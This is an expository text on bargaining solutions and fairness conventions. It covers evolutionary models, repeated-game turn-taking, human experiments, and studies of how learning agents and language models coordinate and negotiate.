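Suppose the custom is to split $100 evenly, and slightly more than 2% of the first class starts asking for $51. Someone in the second class who still asks for $50 now averages less than $49. Asking for $49 always succeeds, so the second class switches to asking for $49. In the contract model, by contrast, a person who asked for $49 would get nothing from anyone still asking for $50, so the second class would switch only after more than half of the first class had asked for $51.

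In the demand game, a class concedes once the chance of a clash exceeds the percentage of its payoff that it would lose by conceding. A custom is hardest to overturn when this percentage is the same for both classes, which is the condition for the Nash solution. So the choice between the two solutions depends on what happens when people ask for less than they could have had. Young says this shows how sensitive the outcome is to the details of the model.

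### Who errs, and how often

In Young's contract model, the people whose errors overturn a custom lose from the change. Members of the first class overturn B by mistakenly switching to S, which they like less. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2010), in *Evolutionary bargaining with intentional idiosyncratic play*, find this implausible. An employer who locks out demanding workers departs from custom in the hope of better terms.

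They therefore assume that people deviate only towards contracts they would prefer, and show that when the classes are the same size, this changes the selected solution from Kalai–Smorodinsky to Nash. In their example, three contracts are worth (5, 60), (12, 20) and (36, 1) to the two classes. With random errors, the selected contract is (12, 20), where each class gets a third of its best payoff. With self-serving errors, it is (5, 60), which has the largest product of payoffs.

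People may also err less often when an error would lower their payoff more. In *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, Hwang, Lim and colleagues consider errors that do and don't follow this pattern, and in each case let the errors be either random or self-serving. When many contracts are available, the four combinations select four different bargaining solutions.

The table also shows each combination applied to the two-venue game. If all errors are equally likely, the difficulty of leaving a custom is the fraction of a class that must err. If errors that bring larger losses are rarer, the difficulty is that fraction multiplied by each person's loss from erring.

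| Errors | Solution selected | Difficulty of leaving B | Difficulty of leaving S | Custom that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, equally likely | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 1/3 | 2/7 | B |
| Self-serving, equally likely | Nash | 5/7 | 2/3 | B |
| Random, rarer when costly | Logit | 5/7 | 4/7 | B |
| Self-serving, rarer when costly | Egalitarian | 5/7 | 4/3 | S |

S lasts only in the final case. A member of the second class loses 1 by trying S when everyone else goes to B, while a member of the first class loses 2 by trying B when everyone else goes to S. More generally, the class with the lower payoff loses less by holding out for a better contract, so the custom that lasts is the one that makes the lower payoff as high as possible.

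This result depends on the units. If we multiply the second class's payoffs by four, the difficulty of leaving B rises to 20/7 and B lasts. Hwang and colleagues explain that when people make an error less often the more payoff it loses them, differences in payoff produce differences in error rates, which an observer can compare between people. That gives the units a meaning, but as a measure of how readily people take a risk, not how much they benefit.

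Under the logit solution, which Hwang and colleagues introduce, raising a class's best possible payoff can lower what it gets. If the frontier is a straight line and each class can get at most 1, both get 0.5. If the first class's best payoff rises to 1.1, it gets only about 0.47, because its better prospects make it quicker to abandon the customs that favour it. This is not a plausible principle of fairness, but it follows from a standard model of how people choose.

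### An experiment with hidden payoffs

Hwang and colleagues tested which kind of error people make, using 100 participants in Hong Kong. In each of five sessions, two groups of ten played 200 rounds with five possible contracts. Participants knew their own payoffs and what the other group had chosen in the last round, but not the other group's payoffs, so they couldn't simply apply a fairness rule they already held.

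More than 90% of choices were best replies. Of the 1,012 that were not, 83% were for contracts that would have paid the player at least as much as the best reply if both sides had chosen them. People also deviated more often when their best reply paid less. Both findings support the assumptions in the last row of the table. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the egalitarian solution is the most likely long-run custom of the four.

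The conventions the groups reached do not confirm this. Three sessions settled on the Nash contract, one on the egalitarian contract, and one on a contract that both the Kalai–Smorodinsky and logit solutions select. Hwang and colleagues point out that 200 rounds are too few to reveal a long-run custom. In three pilot sessions where participants could see each other's payoffs, all the groups settled on equal payoffs within a few rounds. Such quick agreement looks more like a habit from outside the laboratory than the slow effect of errors.

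### Crop shares in Illinois

Custom can affect real contracts even when competition is strong. Young and Burke (2000), in *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, studied 935 Illinois farm leases from 1995 under which landlords and tenants shared the crop. Over 90% gave the tenant half or two thirds. Half was standard in the north, while two thirds and three fifths were most common in the south, where the soil is poorer on average.

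Soil quality explains some of this difference, since a tenant on poor land needs a larger share to earn the same income. But the best farms in a county can be nearly twice as productive as the worst, and almost all northern farms still used the same share. Most southern tenants also got more than northern tenants on equally good soil, even though wages were lower in the south. The division of other costs didn't cancel out these differences.

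Young and Burke explain that people care about local practice as well as returns, which produces patches of uniform contracts with sudden changes at the borders. The leases are good evidence that custom can override differences between farms, but weaker evidence for any bargaining solution, because the shares cluster on simple fractions, which none of the solutions would favour.

### The cheapest norm to enforce

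A society may also keep a custom because it costs little to enforce. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, imagines two people making a product worth $1. Either could steal it unfinished and sell it for 60 cents. A norm against stealing works only if the penalty is at least 60 cents minus the thief's agreed share. An even split needs a penalty of 10 cents, and a split of 70 to 30 needs one of 30 cents. If heavier penalties cost society more, the even split costs the least to enforce.

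Now suppose that people can try to grab any amount, and that the only punishment is a chance that the deal collapses and leaves them with nothing. If this chance is the same for every attempt, anyone who grabs will try to take everything. The norm that needs the least punishment to deter grabbing then gives each player the same fraction of the payoff they would get from the whole dollar, which is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. If larger grabs are more likely to fail, people are mainly tempted to take a little extra. Under the norm that then needs the least punishment, another cent would raise each player's payoff by the same percentage, which gives the Nash solution.

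The difference matters if one player is more cautious than the other. The table uses the payoffs from the tariff example, with the second player as the cautious one.

| What happens to someone who takes too much | Cheapest norm | Shares of the dollar |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed penalty in money | Equal money | 50% and 50% |
| The same chance of collapse for any grab | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 62% and 38% |
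| A chance of collapse that rises with the grab | Nash | 67% and 33% |

Under Tatur's general theorem, other forms of punishment could give the cautious player anything from about 29% to a maximum of 50%.

A player who can steal more easily also gets a larger share. If stealing costs the second player 5 cents and the first player nothing, the norm that is cheapest to enforce gives the first player 52.5 cents and the second 47.5. Like Matthew with his trumpet, the first player gains from an ability to do harm that he never uses. A society has some reason to adopt this division because it saves on enforcement, but that doesn't give the second player a reason to think it just.

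### Binmore and the original position

In *Natural Justice* (2005), the economist Ken Binmore argues that fairness norms evolved because they help people choose between equilibria without a damaging fight. Unlike Gauthier, he does not try to show that reason alone requires anyone to be fair.

Binmore's account centres on the original position, a thought experiment in which people choose an arrangement before they know which role they will have. Suppose the payoffs in the two-venue game can be compared between players. Someone equally likely to be either player expects 3 from B and 2 from S. If an outside authority will enforce the choice, both people should choose B, the utilitarian solution.

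Without such an authority, whoever turns out to be player 2 can object to being bound by the luck of the draw and call for another. An arrangement is safe from this demand only if neither player would gain from a new draw. Meeting at S passes this test because both players get 2. Binmore therefore expects people to divide gains equally when no outsider can enforce their agreements.

One difficulty is that B does not need outside enforcement either. If player 2 protests by going to S alone, he gets nothing. Player 1 has no reason to grant him a new draw unless they already share a norm that lets people reopen such questions. Binmore's theory holds only if evolution produced that norm, and we can't determine from the payoffs whether it did.

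People also need a way to compare their gains. Binmore thinks that culture supplies a standard for this, and that the standard adapts over time to the balance of power. If the friends adopted the exchange rate at which the Nash solution gives equal gains, they would call the result equal, but the rate would only reflect what each could get by bargaining.

### Lasting is not the same as being fair

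A custom can survive because the people it harms find it hard to change. Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017) show that a convention that is both unequal and inefficient can last if errors are sufficiently self-serving and the disadvantaged class is large enough compared with the elite.

Suppose one custom gives each member of the elite 5 and each member of the other class 1, another gives everyone 3.5, and people err only in their own favour. The elite has 100 members and the other class has 140. To overturn the unequal custom, 83 members of the larger class would have to hold out for equality at the same time. To overturn the equal custom, only 78 members of the elite would have to hold out for more. The unequal custom therefore lasts longer, although its total payoff is lower. The larger class loses because more of its members must deviate at once, regardless of what they deserve.

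The example also counts against a more modest defence of these models, Young's conjecture that, whatever the details, evolution tends to favour customs near the middle of the frontier, where both sides do fairly well. The conjecture is plausible for classes of equal size, but in this example a difference in their sizes is enough to make the more extreme custom last.

The philosopher Justin Bruner and others object that evolutionary arguments for particular bargaining solutions depend on modelling assumptions. This objection applies especially to asymmetric games. In *State-Dependent Stochastic Stability and the Non-Existence of Conventions*, Ille finds that letting the chance of an error depend on the payoff lost can change which custom lasts in a two-option game, unless the payoffs have a certain kind of symmetry.

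Even the right model would be of little help to a player deciding where to go tonight. If the whole town currently goes to S, a newcomer in player 1's position should go there too, although B may prevail over the next 30,000 years.

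## Repeated games: taking turns when the turns are worth different amounts

When a town pairs strangers every evening, its custom has to work for people who may never meet again. Two friends who meet repeatedly can take turns instead.

Suppose the friends in the two-venue game go to B one evening and S the next, and keep alternating. Each meeting is an equilibrium of the single-evening game, so neither friend gains that evening by breaking the schedule, and neither gains later if the other keeps to it. Alternating is therefore an equilibrium even without threats of punishment, however little the friends value future evenings.

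The same is true of any other schedule of meetings, including B every evening. The friends can now share the evenings without tossing a coin, but they still have to decide how many each gets.

### What the folk theorem allows

Repetition can also sustain outcomes that would not be equilibria on a single evening. Suppose the friends repeat a cycle of going to B, going to S, and deliberately spending an evening apart. Their average payoffs are (7/3, 1). Either could do better on the third evening by joining the other. But suppose each plans to respond to any departure from the cycle by randomising from then on, in the proportions that hold the other to their maximin payoff. Player 1 might gain 5 once by deviating, but her average would then fall from 7/3 to 10/7. Player 2's would fall from 1 to 2/3.

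These punishments are credible because they are the strategies from the equilibrium where both friends randomise, so neither can gain by abandoning the punishment once it has started.

The folk theorem generalises the example. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* uses a version in which players care about their average payoff over an unlimited number of rounds. Any feasible payoff pair is then the result of some equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the other could hold them to. In the two-venue game, these pairs include the whole frontier and cover about 70% of the area of the feasible triangle, whereas a single evening has only three equilibria. A player therefore has very little reason to aim for an arrangement just because it is an equilibrium of the repeated game.

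### From a rule to a schedule

Any rule that gives the weights for a coin flip also gives a schedule of turns in the same proportions. The table includes one rule that measures gains relative to the maximin payoffs, to show how awkward the proportions can become.

| Rule | Evenings at B and at S | Length of the cycle | Possible orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple alternation | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Nash | 2 and 1 | 3 | 3 |
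| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6 and 5 | 11 | 462 |
| Egalitarian, from maximin payoffs | 4 and 17 | 21 | 5,985 |

Friends who have agreed to split eleven evenings six to five still have to agree on one of 462 possible orders. If they can't talk, they would have to watch each other for weeks to work out which order the other has in mind. With simple alternation, they only have to settle who gets the first turn, and a player can guess the pattern after a few evenings.

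Compared with the Kalai–Smorodinsky schedule, simple alternation lowers player 1's average payoff by less than 4% and raises player 2's by about 3%. Missing one meeting in every eleven evenings would lower each player's average payoff by about 9%. Both players therefore do better with equal turns than with a more exact schedule that leads them to miss meetings that often.

The argument for equal turns is weaker against the Nash schedule of two evenings at B for every one at S. Player 1 loses 12.5% if they take equal turns instead, and she can reasonably say that two to one is almost as easy to follow.

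### Who goes first

If the friends are impatient, going first is an advantage. Suppose each evening counts δ times as much as the one before. Whoever goes first then gets their favourite venue for a fraction 1/(1 + δ) of the total weight, which is about 52.6% when δ = 0.9. At that δ, the friends' weighted averages are (3.58, 1.47) if they start at B and (3.42, 1.53) if they start at S. Tossing a fair coin to choose the first venue would remove this advantage.

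Impatience can also make one schedule give the same payoffs as another. If the friends alternate, starting at B, their weighted averages equal the Kalai–Smorodinsky payoffs when δ is 5/6 and the Nash payoffs when δ is 1/2. Equal turns therefore don't divide the evenings' value equally unless the friends are very patient.

When one friend is more impatient than the other, both can gain by trading early turns for later ones. Suppose δ is 0.5 for player 1 and 0.9 for player 2. Going first raises player 1's weighted average from 3 to 4 and lowers player 2's by about 0.05. If they then moved their seventh evening from B to S, player 2 would recover the whole loss and player 1 would lose about 0.02.

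### Turn-taking for cents

In *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, Hawkins and Goldstone (2016) tested how people share a prize that only one of them can have at a time. In their game, the Battle of the Exes, two former partners want coffee at the same time. One café is better than the other, but if both go to the same one, neither enjoys the break.

In the experiment, 284 pairs of people played 50 or 60 rounds online for real money. Each player sent a marker on the screen to one of two targets. One target paid 1 cent. The other paid 2 cents in some conditions and 4 cents in others. If both players went to the same target, they got nothing. Some pairs could watch each other's markers and change direction on the way, while others had to commit to a target at the start.

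Pairs who could change direction earned 84% of the available money on average, compared with about 70% for pairs who could not. Some pairs took turns at the better target. In others, each player kept to one location, which also shared the better payoff equally in the long run because the computer placed it at random. Keeping to one location was more common among players who could not change direction.

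Higher stakes led to more conflict at first and less later. When the better target paid 4 cents rather than 2, players who could change direction took longer to give way in the early rounds, but their behaviour later became more predictable. Hawkins and Goldstone suggest that when little is at stake, people can settle each round as it comes and have less need for a convention.

Conventions may also be more likely to last if people form them without watching each other. In *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, all 10 pairs that formed a convention while their view was blocked kept one when they could see. Of the 9 pairs that formed one with a clear view, 3 lost it after the experimenters blocked the view. The samples are small, but the results fit the idea that people depend less on a shared rule when they can adjust as they go.

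Hawkins and Goldstone also measured fairness. For each pair, they counted how often each player got the better payoff and divided the smaller count by the larger. The averages were 0.69 for pairs who could change direction, and 0.62 and 0.51 for the other pairs at low and high stakes. Two players who chose targets by tossing coins for 50 rounds would average about 0.74, but they would earn only half the money. The high earnings are therefore better evidence of coordination than the fairness scores.

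The players were also in identical positions, since the better target paid the same to whoever reached it. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all recommend equal turns in such a game, so the results can't show what people do when a turn is worth more to one player. Roth and Malouf's experiments with chips suggest that this depends on whether the players can see each other's payoffs. Friends who can't would probably take equal turns, but if the payoffs were visible amounts of money, player 2 could argue for more evenings at S.

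### Equal totals without turns

An equal number of wins doesn't show that players are taking turns. If A and B stand for the winner of each round, ABABAB and AAABBB both give each player three wins, but in the second, player B has to wait three rounds and trust that the turn will come.

*The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can mislead researchers who study learning agents. In the paper's game, two to ten agents compete for a jar of honey. An agent that reaches it alone gets the full reward. If several arrive together, each gets a small share, but if all the agents arrive together, none of them gets anything. The agents use Q-learning, estimating from experience how much reward each action will bring and increasingly choosing the action with the highest estimate.

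The trained agents often scored above 0.9 on a standard measure of how equally they shared the rewards. Papadopoulos and colleagues then used six new measures that compare the order of wins with perfect rotation, and on all six the trained agents did worse than agents choosing at random. On one of these measures, trained agents with no memory of earlier rounds scored 20% below random play in groups of two and 92% below it in groups of ten.

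An agent that always responds to the same situation in the same way cannot take turns unless it has some record of whose turn it is. But memory alone was not enough. On the same measure, agents with memory scored 76% below random play in groups of five and 10% below in groups of ten.

Papadopoulos and colleagues chose Q-learning as a simple baseline, not as the best available method, so these results do not show that learning agents in general fail to take turns. They also describe earlier work by Gasparrini and Sanchez-Fibla, whose agents learned to alternate in a two-player Battle of the Exes when they could respond to each other's movements and gave losses more weight than gains.

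### Language models and the other player's turn

Language models are trained on text about turn-taking, so they might find the pattern without thousands of rounds of practice. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4 and several other models of its time. In the main coordination game, the players get (10, 7) if they both choose the first option, (7, 10) if they both choose the second and nothing if they differ. The players play ten rounds and can see the full history.

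GPT-4 did well against partners who always chose the same option. Against a simple program that alternated, it kept choosing its preferred option, so the two matched only half the time. It averaged 5 points a round, when following the pattern would have given it 8.5. Changing the wording, the order of the options or the story around the game made no difference. When Akata and colleagues gradually changed the payoffs, GPT-4 still always chose whichever option it now preferred instead of alternating.

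Holding out for its favourite option can score higher for GPT-4 than alternating, but only if its partner gives way quickly. Over ten rounds, GPT-4 would get 85 by alternating and 100 if both players chose its favourite every time. If the partner gave way after one missed round, GPT-4 would get 90. After two missed rounds it would get 80, which is less than it would get by alternating. The program it played against never gave way, so holding out could only do worse than alternating.

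GPT-4 recognized the other player's pattern even though it did not alternate itself. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the other player's next choice, its predictions were correct from the fifth round on, or from the third when it only observed the game. They then asked it to make a prediction before choosing, and it began to alternate from the fifth round.

The prompt also helped in games with people. Akata and colleagues had 195 participants play against GPT-4, either with or without the prompt. People who faced the prompted version matched its choices more often and scored higher. They were also more likely to believe they had played against a person.

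In the original tests, the models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not write out any reasoning first. Later models often reason before they answer, so we may learn little about them from GPT-4's failure.

Somewhat newer models differed widely in tests. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), pairs of agents played repeated versions of the same kind of game. By the last rounds, agents based on Claude 3.5 matched almost every time, those based on GPT-4o matched moderately often, and those based on Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated.

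Letting the agents talk did not reliably help them coordinate. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick in July 2025, with payoffs of (10, 7) and (7, 10). They told each agent to be cooperative or selfish, and in half the conditions the agents exchanged messages before every choice. Without messages, GPT-4o agents went from almost never matching to matching moderately often over ten rounds, but with messages they improved only slightly. Llama 4 Maverick agents improved a little without messages and got slightly worse with them. Buscemi and colleagues warn that the results were unstable, partly because they ran fewer trials of this game than of the prisoner's dilemma.

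Neither set of results shows whether the agents took turns. Two agents that always chose the first option would match every time and earn a total of 17 a round, the same as if they had alternated, but one would get 10 every round and the other 7. To detect turn-taking, researchers would need to report which option the agents matched on in each round.

### Computing a fair schedule

A designer can compute a fair schedule and the threats that support it, rather than hoping that agents learn to share. Michael Littman and Peter Stone showed in 2005 how to do this quickly for repeated games whose strategies fit in a table. Enrique Munoz de Cote and Littman extended the method in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* to games in which each round consists of many moves, which makes listing every strategy impractical.

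Their algorithm looks for the egalitarian solution, with gains measured from the maximin payoffs:

1. Calculate each player's maximin payoff, and the strategy the other would use to hold them to it.
2. Find the joint plan that is best for player 1 and the one that is best for player 2. If the player whom a plan favours still gains no more than the other, choose that plan and go to step 5.
3. Otherwise, find the weights on the two players' payoffs that make the plans equally good, and look for a joint plan with a higher weighted total. If there is one, it replaces whichever of the two plans favours the same player. Repeat until the search finds no improvement or is precise enough.
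4. Alternate between the last two plans in the proportion that gives both players equal gains.
5. Add the threat that if either player departs from the schedule, the other will hold them to their maximin payoff.

In the two-venue game, the best plans for the two players are B and S. They have the same weighted total when player 1's payoffs have a weight of 1/4 and player 2's have a weight of 3/4. No other plan has a higher total with these weights, so the search stops at once. The algorithm then schedules 4 evenings at B for every 17 at S. In larger games, each repetition of step 3 at least halves the area left to search, so doubling the precision takes only about two more repetitions.

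Munoz de Cote and Littman tried the method on games in which two players move around a grid. Reaching a goal is worth 100, and each step reduces a player's payoff, but standing still does not. In one of these games, their method gives each player 37.2, while a rival method gives one player 32.1 and the other 42.1. Sharing equally doesn't lower the total, which is 74.4 with their method and 74.2 with the rival method.

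The algorithm still depends on the fairness rule its designer chose. Munoz de Cote and Littman say other targets, including the Nash solution, are defensible. The egalitarian target also depends on the units of the payoffs.

The threats become dangerous if the two players use different targets. Suppose player 1's program aims for the Nash solution measured from the maximin payoffs, with 4 evenings at B for every 3 at S, while player 2's aims for 4 at B for every 17 at S. Eventually the schedules call for different venues, and each program treats the other's choice as a breach. Each then punishes the other permanently, and the friends average (10/7, 2/3), although each would get more under the other's schedule.

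### When players change places

So far, player 1 has always had more to gain from B than player 2. The computer scientist Dave de Jonge argues that agents that are equally likely to fill either role should maximise the sum of the payoffs. For example, an agent that acts for many people may be in player 1's position in one game and player 2's in the next.

Suppose two agents swap roles every evening. If they always go to B, each gets 5 one evening and 1 the next, for an average of 3. Each would average 2.67 under the Nash schedule, 2.5 if they took equal turns at B and S, and 2 if they always went to S. Always going to B now amounts to taking turns, because the agents alternate in the role of player 1.

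Swapping roles also makes the sum of the payoffs more meaningful, because an agent that will fill both roles can compare the payoffs using its own preferences over combinations of role and venue. Two agents could still have different preferences, and then they might disagree about which venue gives the greatest total.

The roles don't have to be equally likely for the argument to work in this game. If an agent is player 1 a fraction q of the time and the friends go to B with probability p, its average payoff is 2 + p(4q − 1), so it prefers more evenings at B whenever q is above 1/4. The two agents therefore agree on B as long as each is player 1 more than a quarter of the time.

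Below that level, the argument fails for one of them. Landlords and tenants rarely change places, and an agent that acts only for tenants will never get back the gains it gives up to landlords. Binmore's original position asks people in fixed roles to imagine a swap, but imagining it does not raise their payoffs. If such an agent is always player 2, each evening at B gives it 1 less than an evening at S, and no later evening makes up for the loss.

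Even agents that do swap roles have to trust each other. When an agent is player 2, it gives up its favourite venue, expecting others to do the same when it is player 1. If the others choose B only when they are player 1 and insist on S when they are player 2, an agent that follows the rule in both roles meets them only when it is player 2, so it gets 1 in those games and nothing in the rest.

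## AI agents trained separately with different fairness rules

Suppose two companies each train an agent to do business with the other's. Both want fair agreements, but each chooses its own fairness rule, and neither learns the other's choice before the agents meet. Stastny and colleagues formulated this problem for learning agents in 2021 and called it normative disagreement. They pointed out that most of the games used to study cooperation between such agents have a single cooperative outcome. Designers who want cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma therefore want the same outcome, but in the venue game they can want different ones.

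### Training together and apart

Their simplest experiment repeats the version of the venue game in which B is worth (4, 1) and S is worth (2, 2). An agent that maximizes the total payoff goes to B, and one that protects the worse-off player goes to S. Tossing a fair coin to choose between B and S gives (3, 1.5) on average, which is both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

Two designers who both favour the greatest total reward can also clash if they measure rewards in different units. Stastny and colleagues assume that each agent knows the other's rewards exactly, so their experiments leave out this kind of disagreement.

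They used two training methods. In one, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), the designer does not specify a fairness rule. An ordinary learning agent changes its strategy to raise its own reward against the other agent's current strategy. A LOLA agent also accounts for how its change will affect the other agent's next learning step.

The other method is approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich published in 2017. Here the designer does choose a fairness rule. The agent learns a cooperative strategy that scores highest under that rule and a punishing strategy that keeps the other agent's reward as low as possible. During play, it compares the reward from the other agent's actual move with the reward from the cooperative move. If it detects defection, it punishes for a while and then returns to cooperation.

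Stastny and colleagues gave these agents one of two rules: maximise the total reward, or maximise the total minus a penalty for unequal rewards. For a single evening, B has a value of 5 − 3β under the second rule, where β is the weight of the penalty, and S has a value of 4, so the rule favours S when β is above 1/3.

They then compared self-play, where two agents that trained together play each other, with cross-play, where the two agents trained separately. They scored each pair by how close it came to the best result under each rule, from 0 for a complete failure to cooperate to 1 for the best result, and kept the higher score. Always meeting at B or always meeting at S scores 1. The method penalizes compromises slightly, since choosing between B and S with a fair coin can score as little as 0.9 in this game even though it wastes nothing.

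In a prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game with one cooperative outcome, agents usually cooperated even when they had trained separately. In the venue game, training separately lowered the score slightly when the agents had the same fairness rule and a lot when they had different ones.

LOLA agents also often failed to coordinate with agents from other training runs, although nobody had given them a fairness rule. Each pair trained together did well, but different runs settled on different efficient outcomes. Companies can therefore end up with incompatible agents even if they use the same training method and have no views about fairness.

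### When sharing looks like cheating

In the venue game, the tit-for-tat agents did not treat following a different rule as defection, because an agent that goes to the wrong venue gets nothing and so has not gained at the other's expense. But the agents had no way to respond to the disagreement, so each kept following its own rule.

The second environment is a grid on which a red agent and a blue agent collect coins. Two coins appear at a time, a cooperation coin and a disagreement coin. Both agents must step on the cooperation coin together to collect it, while only the agent of the matching colour can collect the disagreement coin. Their total reward is greatest if they always take the cooperation coin, but one agent then benefits more than the other. A rule that penalises inequality lets the agent who benefits less occasionally take a disagreement coin.

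The table shows the cross-play scores for tit-for-tat agents. An agent that accepts both rules can switch between them, as explained below.

| First agent's rule | Second agent: greatest total | Second agent: penalty for inequality | Second agent: accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Penalty for inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

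Agents with different rules scored 0.12 with the rules assigned one way and 0.92 with them swapped, probably because the rules clash only if the agent who benefits less expects compensation. If that agent takes a disagreement coin and its partner is aiming for the greatest total, the partner's rule doesn't allow the gain, so the partner may punish it. Stastny and colleagues observed agents punishing moves that served an impartial rule. With the rules swapped, the agent who benefits less never takes a disagreement coin, so its partner, which would have allowed it, has nothing to punish.

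These results come from selected training runs. Stastny and colleagues discarded runs of the venue game in which agents aimed for the greatest total but learned to go to S. They also discarded LOLA runs on the grid in which neither agent learned to pick up coins competently. This selection makes it easier to see the effect of disagreement between competent agents, but it means we can't use the scores to estimate how often separately trained agents would disagree in practice. On the grid, LOLA mostly produced agents that shared fairly equally, and pairs from different runs had little extra trouble.

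### Agents that accept more than one rule

Stastny and colleagues' remedy is a norm-adaptive agent, which can follow different rules in different circumstances. Their agent has a set of acceptable fairness rules and starts with one of them. If the other agent seems to be following a different rule, their agent picks again from its set. It punishes the other agent only after ruling out this kind of disagreement over rules.

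Suppose both agents in the venue game accept both rules, and each picks again at random after every missed meeting. They have an even chance of meeting each evening until they first succeed, so they miss one meeting on average, a loss of about 5% in a game of 20 evenings. A flexible agent whose partner accepts only one rule also misses one meeting on average before it settles on that rule.

In the venue game experiments, coordination failed only when the two agents had no fairness rule in common. Accepting more than one rule also helped on the grid. The pairing that scored 0.12 rose to 0.69 when the agent with the inequality penalty accepted both rules, and to 0.91 when its partner did instead.

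The method works only if the designers list the right rules in advance. An agent whose set contains only the greatest-total and equal-gains rules can't recognise a partner that follows the Nash solution. Stastny and colleagues suggest that future agents might discuss which principles to use, for example by comparing the axioms behind different bargaining solutions. The agents would then need a way to settle that discussion.

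### The price of flexibility

A flexible agent that meets a stubborn one ends up playing by the stubborn agent's rule. The table shows the average payoffs in the venue game when each company chooses whether its agent is flexible or insists on the rule that favours its own side. The averages leave out the few meetings missed at the start.

| | Player 2's agent accepts both rules | Player 2's agent insists on S |
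|---|---|---|
| Player 1's agent accepts both rules | (3, 1.5) | (2, 2) |
| Player 1's agent insists on B | (4, 1) | (0, 0) |

Each company does best by making its agent stubborn if the other's is flexible, and flexible if the other's is stubborn. This is a game of chicken, so the companies again have to choose between two equilibria that they rank differently. Using flexible agents has moved the problem from the evening itself to the design of the agents.

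A company that doesn't know the other's design can choose based on how likely the other agent is to be stubborn. If player 2's agent is stubborn with probability s, player 1's company expects a payoff of 4(1 − s) from a stubborn agent and 3(1 − s) + 2s from a flexible one, so a flexible agent is better when s is above 1/3. The threshold is the same for player 2's company because this version of the game is symmetric once we rescale the payoffs.

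Stastny and colleagues describe adding rules to an agent's set as a weak Pareto improvement, meaning neither player ends up worse off. This is right if the partner insists on a rule the agent did not accept before. But if the partner is already flexible, player 1's average payoff falls from 4 to 3 when her agent becomes flexible too.

An agent can also be flexible but biased. Suppose player 1's agent has an 80% chance of picking the rule that favours her, while player 2's agent is equally likely to pick either rule. They still miss only one meeting on average, and they end up at B 80% of the time. Player 2's company has the same reason to bias its agent. If both companies bias their agents equally, B and S are again equally likely, but the agents miss about two meetings instead of one.

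The trade-off arises in any design where it is an equilibrium for both agents to follow the greatest-total rule and also an equilibrium for both to follow the other rule. If player 2's agent insists on S while player 1's follows the rule that favours B, player 2 can't average more than 1. Otherwise he would gain by insisting on S whenever both agents were supposed to go to B, and going to B would not be an equilibrium. For the same reason, player 1 can't average more than 2. Two unexploitable agents with these different rules can therefore get at most (2, 1), which is worse for both than the (3, 1.5) they would get from a fair coin.

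If an agent lets a partner with a different rule do better than this, the partner has a reason not to compromise. Yudkowsky's policy of accepting unfair offers only some of the time follows the same logic. Agents that cannot coordinate can also do much worse than (2, 1), for example when clashing schedules trigger permanent punishment.

### Do language models share a rule?

Stastny and colleagues' agents learned only from rewards in a small game. Language models also learn from large amounts of human writing, so models from different companies might pick up the same conventions. If they did, their users could send them to bargain without first agreeing on a rule.

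Models from different companies behave differently in simple games. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Cooperation in games like the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or reasoning ability.

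Cooperation also changed between model generations, rising in some cases and falling in others. Among Google's models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Two companies' agents that work well together could therefore stop doing so after one company upgrades its model.

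The figures for individual models are less certain than the overall spread. The nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent. The paper's trial counts are also inconsistent, with 54,560 reported for one part of the study but only 51,906 for the whole study.

Even if the figures are right, they measure willingness to cooperate, not which rule a model uses for sharing. A prisoner's dilemma has one cooperative outcome, so defecting does not show that a model prefers a different division. Affonso's bargaining games are more relevant. When models had to demand a share of a fixed sum, average demands in cross-play ranged from 32% to 51%, and cooperative models did not demand less than others. Demands in this range would usually be compatible, but two demands of 32% would leave 36% of the sum unclaimed. The players in such a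 game are in equal positions, so the main fairness rules all recommend an even split.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between a buyer and a seller in unequal positions. The two agree on a quantity and a payment, but only the buyer knows how high demand will be. The table shows the buyer's share of the gain when a model negotiated with a copy of itself.

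| Developer | Average buyer's share | Range across three models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 40% | 38–42% |
| Google | 50% | 44–54% |
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | 70% | 53–91% |

Each model in these negotiations bargains with a copy of itself, so the differences can't come from one developer's model outwitting another's. They look more like different habits about how much buyers and sellers should get. An OpenAI seller usually gets about 60% and a Qwen buyer about 70%. If the two met in Nash's demand game, where both sides name a share at the same time, and each demanded its usual share, both would get nothing because the demands add up to about 130%.

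But Liang and Xu's agents could talk and make offers for up to ten rounds, so they could discover that their expectations differed. Copies of the same model reached agreement 98.9% of the time. When flagship models from different developers negotiated, swapping the buyer and seller roles changed the division of the gain by 7 to 18 percentage points. In these pairings, Gemini 3 Pro got 67% of the gain as a buyer, while Qwen3-Max got 27% as a seller.

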